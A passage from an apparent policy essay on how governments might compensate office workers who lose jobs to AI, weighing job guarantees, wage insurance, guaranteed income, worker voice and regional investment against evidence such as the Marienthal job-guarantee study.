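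Two American proposals might reduce this danger. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects statements supporting a bill that would tax large technology companies and spend the money on workers. One supporter says the bill would fund "paid work that carries a credential", so people could earn a wage while they learn. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that trade unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. A displaced worker might find it less humiliating to get help from a union than from a welfare office, but nobody has tested this proposal.

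### Job guarantees and payment for care work

A job guarantee is a public offer of paid work to anyone who cannot find it elsewhere. The best evidence from a rich country comes from the Austrian municipality of Gramatneusiedl, which includes Marienthal, the site of a famous 1930s study of unemployment. From October 2020, the public employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Most worked on local projects for a social enterprise, and all earned at least the minimum wage that unions and employers had agreed. Nobody turned the offer down. People could have refused any job and kept their full benefits, according to INET Oxford, a research institute.

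Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly chose half of the 62 participants to start the program four months before the rest, then compared the two groups while the second was still waiting. The early starters had about €390 more a month and scored 0.138 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of social recognition. They did not rate their own social status any higher, averaging 0.590 against 0.604 for those still waiting. Only about 20 people in each group answered the survey, so the comparison could have missed a gain of up to about 0.09.

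The people still waiting for a job already rated their status 0.115 higher than long-term unemployed people in similar towns, after adjustment for differences between the two groups. A year later, when everyone had started work, participants' ratings were 0.132 higher. Kasy and Lehner suggest that the prospect of a job had raised people's status before the work began. If so, a job guarantee may help people who never use it. But people were not randomly assigned to towns, and only about a third of those asked in the comparison towns answered the survey.

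The gain in recognition is some of the best evidence that a policy can restore part of the social standing that unemployed people lose. This evidence may not apply to office workers who have just lost their jobs to AI. The participants had been unemployed for more than four of the previous ten years on average, so almost any decent job would have improved their position, whereas an office manager might regard the same job as a demotion.

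In their 2026 brief, Kasy and Lehner put the programme's net public cost at about €220 per participant per month, and the gain in participants' income at €153. They found no evidence that the programme displaced ordinary jobs. Costs could be quite different in a programme for millions of people. Chan and colleagues also warn against dependence on the state. Public-sector jobs in the Gulf states have supported high well-being but made citizens reluctant to accept lower-paid work elsewhere.

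American politicians have proposed larger schemes. According to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026), the Democratic congresswoman Ayanna Pressley wants a national job guarantee that pays at least $25 an hour. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens, the units of text that AI models process, to fund jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Communities need this work, which should make it easier for the people doing it to win respect.

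Governments could also pay people for care or civic work without employing them. Under Anthropic's proposal, if unemployment reached about 10%, people who had used up their unemployment insurance would receive a basic benefit, and those who took on roles in fields such as care, education or restoring ecosystems would receive more. Jacobs's survey suggests that this would suit some workers much better than others. It found that 57% of intrinsic workers and 51% of community workers would turn to caregiving or volunteering if they lost their jobs but kept an income, whereas 79% of transactional workers would choose leisure or travel. People who already work in care may also lose standing if the government treats their occupation as something any displaced office worker can do for a benefit supplement.

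### A say over AI, regional investment and slower adoption

Giving workers a say over AI could protect their standing before they lose it. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes formal input for workers into how employers use AI. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters union, praises Kelly's bill for putting "working people at the table". The best evidence for these ideas is indirect. Chan and colleagues conclude that people who choose to stop working fare much better than those who have no choice, which helps explain why retirees are generally happier than the unemployed. But a seat on a committee gives workers much less control than deciding when to retire. Consulting workers would mostly take up managers' time and cause some delay, and workers could feel less respected than before if the firm ignored their advice. People the firm never hired would have no say.

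Regional investment is meant to restore a place's standing. In *Geography of Grievance*, Kim and Pelc (2026) surveyed more than 7,300 Americans and found that people in industrial hubs, areas known for one industry, saw job losses as more damaging to their region's national standing. This held even among people who ranked their personal status equally. In the 2016 election, job losses in hubs were associated with more support for Trump, while losses in industries spread across the country were associated with more support for the Democrats.

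Kim and Pelc see the loss of regional standing as a reason to direct help to declining regions, but their evidence doesn't address whether public money can restore that standing. Gingrich argues for creating new economic winners as well as compensating losers, and a successful new employer might do this in a town. It would do less for displaced office workers scattered across a large city, where much of the exposure to AI is. The cost depends on the project, and some of the new jobs may go to people who move in.

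Slower adoption would let workers keep their pay, colleagues and occupation for longer. Anthropic would support rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement if AI disrupted work faster than the economy could adapt, as long as they applied to every firm. For now, it suggests tax credits for companies that move staff into new roles, though it warns that such subsidies can keep unproductive firms in business. OpenAI's proposals include a four-day week with no cut in pay.

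Delay sacrifices the output that faster adoption would have produced, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that loss. It may also increase support for right-wing populists, since Kurer's results suggest that routine workers are most drawn to them while they remain in declining jobs. A policy that kept more people in such jobs could protect their incomes but prolong their anxiety, unless it also guaranteed that they could stay until retirement or move to a better job.

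### One office worker under three schemes

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from some of the schemes' terms. A 50-year-old woman loses a $60,000 office job to AI. As in the example of Jacobs's formula, the job was also worth $2,000 a year to her in standing, $3,000 in purpose and $1,000 in companionship. The only job she can find, as a receptionist, pays $40,000 and provides the same companionship but half the standing and purpose.

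Wage insurance pays her half of the $20,000 difference for two years. A guaranteed income pays $12,000 a year whether or not she works. A job guarantee at $25 an hour pays $52,000 for a full-time year. If the guaranteed job is useful, she loses only $500 worth of standing and $500 worth of purpose. If it is make-work, she still has the company of coworkers but loses all the standing and purpose. The table shows her annual losses, ignoring taxes and other benefits.

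| Scheme | Total income | Lost income | Lost standing | Lost purpose and company | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance, first two years | $50,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $12,500 |
| Wage insurance, after it ends | $40,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $22,500 |
| Guaranteed income, working as a receptionist | $52,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $10,500 |
| Guaranteed income, no job | $12,000 | $48,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $54,000 |
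| Job guarantee, useful work | $52,000 | $8,000 | $500 | $500 | $9,000 |
| Job guarantee, make-work | $52,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $13,000 |

Under every scheme, most of her loss is financial. The guaranteed income works well if she can find a job, and so does wage insurance for the two years it lasts. If AI has also taken over reception work, wage insurance pays nothing and she loses the full $66,000. The job guarantee protects her in that case, and even make-work leaves her better off than wage insurance does after that two-year period.

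The quality of the guaranteed job matters much more to someone who cares a great deal about standing. If she valued standing ten times as much, her total loss would be $13,500 with useful work and $31,000 with make-work. She would then be better off as a receptionist with wage insurance than in the make-work job, at least for the first two years, when her loss would be $21,500.

### When the state should support work for its own sake

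It may seem obvious that the state should subsidise jobs if people value work for more than the pay. Korinek and Juelfs show why this does not follow. Someone who enjoys a job will accept a lower wage to keep it, so the enjoyment already influences the decision to work. In their model, a subsidy is justified only if work benefits other people, or if workers misjudge what it does for them. In simplified notation, the best subsidy for an extra hour of work is

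s = (E + B − P) / u

E is the benefit to other people, B is the true non-monetary benefit to the worker, and P is the benefit the worker perceives. The value to the worker of an extra dollar, u, converts the result into money. Suppose an hour of work gives other people a benefit worth $1 and gives the worker a non-monetary benefit worth $3, which the worker perceives as only $2. The subsidy should be $2. If the worker judged the benefit correctly, the subsidy should be $1, and if nobody else benefited either, it should be zero, however much the worker enjoyed the job.

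Companionship at work is a good candidate for support under this rule, because each person who goes to work also provides it to others. So is political stability, if widespread employment helps to maintain it. But Korinek and Juelfs point out that people who work hard to rise in status harm those they overtake, which makes E negative and could justify a tax.

If machines eventually do all work for less than it costs a person to live, Korinek and Juelfs would prefer an unconditional basic income to benefits that require work. People could still work for pleasure. Governments would have trouble agreeing on which benefits of work deserve a subsidy, and new customs and institutions may be a better way to provide those benefits. But Korinek and Juelfs accept that attitudes to work could take a generation to change, and that the state may need to support jobs in the meantime for people who want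 them.

The model is less convincing about esteem because it assumes that a job's non-monetary value depends on the hours worked and the worker's type, regardless of what other people think of the job. But people may stop respecting a job once they know it exists only because of a subsidy. Supporting work that others find useful would reduce this problem, which is another argument for care and construction over invented tasks.

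### Equal respect and higher rank

A state cannot raise everyone's rank, because raising one group lowers another. It therefore cannot keep a promise to restore everyone's former position, but it can still promise equal respect. A compensation office can process claims quickly, avoid intrusive questions and apply the same rules to everyone without lowering anyone else's rank.

The Austrian randomised comparison fits this distinction, since participants felt more recognised but did not rate their status higher, though the samples were too small for the difference to be strong evidence. Equal treatment may also satisfy a clerk who feels that officials look down on him, but not a senior lawyer who misses being admired. A government controls how its own staff behave but not what the neighbours think, so it can probably avoid adding to people's loss of standing more easily than it can reverse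 the loss.

### Standing that rested on privilege

Some lost standing was unjust, and nobody deserves compensation for other people becoming their equals. Gidron and Hall, for example, describe some men as relying on superiority to women. Kim and Pelc note that political economists have mostly understood the sense of loss as a dominant group's fear for its position, particularly its racial position.

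Governments often cannot tell how much of a person's standing came from privilege. A printer in a highly skilled trade that kept women out, for example, earned some respect for his skill, but some may have depended on the exclusion. A government does not have to separate the two if it compensates everyone who loses their work on the same terms. The printer and the woman who typed the firm's letters would then have equal claims. Regional investment needs more caution, because a programme that rebuilds a town's old male-dominated industry and neglects its care homes could restore the privilege along with the jobs.

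### Dignity as an excuse for withholding cash

Politicians who do not want to pay benefits can say that people need the dignity of work instead. AI companies may be tempted to make a similar argument, since taxes on them could fund a basic income. Chan and colleagues, who work for Google DeepMind, call purely material measures such as basic income "valuable but highly insufficient". Anthropic also says there is dignity in work, but devotes most of its framework to financial support and says it is willing to pay its fair share.

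The evidence supports offering good jobs in addition to cash, not in place of it. In Austria, people could refuse a guaranteed job and keep their benefits, a choice that a work requirement removes. Kasy and Lehner argue that such a requirement cannot make recipients better off by their own judgement, because people who receive an unconditional payment are still free to work. The exception is people who underestimate how much a job would benefit them, but a voluntary offer might persuade many of them to take one.

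Many displaced workers would also lack money long before they received any help with standing. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats want American unemployment benefits to last 52 weeks, rather than the current standard maximum of 26, when unemployment reaches 8.5%. A worker whose benefits run out after six months is likely to need money for rent more urgently than recognition.

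### Whether preventing backlash is a proper aim

Governments have an interest in political stability, and democratic governments should remove causes of anger. But voting for a populist party and demanding strict rules for AI are both legal. If a government pays people in order to stop them from doing either, it is using public money to quieten its opponents.

Compensating workers only to reduce backlash would distribute the money unfairly. Baccini and Weymouth found that manufacturing layoffs moved white voters towards Republican challengers more than they moved voters of colour. Such a policy would therefore give more to white workers than to equally harmed workers of colour, and little to workers who blamed themselves and didn't vote.

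Justice is a better basis for compensation than the threat of backlash. An essay from the IEET, a technology ethics institute, discusses an argument by the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog that a fair society must consider how it distributes the non-monetary goods of work as well as income. On this view, displaced workers can have a claim to help even if they pose no threat to anyone. The argument does not settle how much help they should get, or whether their claims should take priority over those of people who never had a good job.

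The motives of AI companies deserve particular scrutiny because less public anger could mean less regulation. Fortune (2026) reports that many readers of OpenAI's proposals questioned how far to trust the company's motives. In *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), Anthropic commits $200 million to outside research on how to prepare society for the economic effects of AI. This research could fill some gaps in the evidence, but Anthropic has a stake in the results.

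Preventing violence is a much less controversial aim than changing votes, but compensation may do little to help, since none of the recorded motives for the recent attacks was a lost job.
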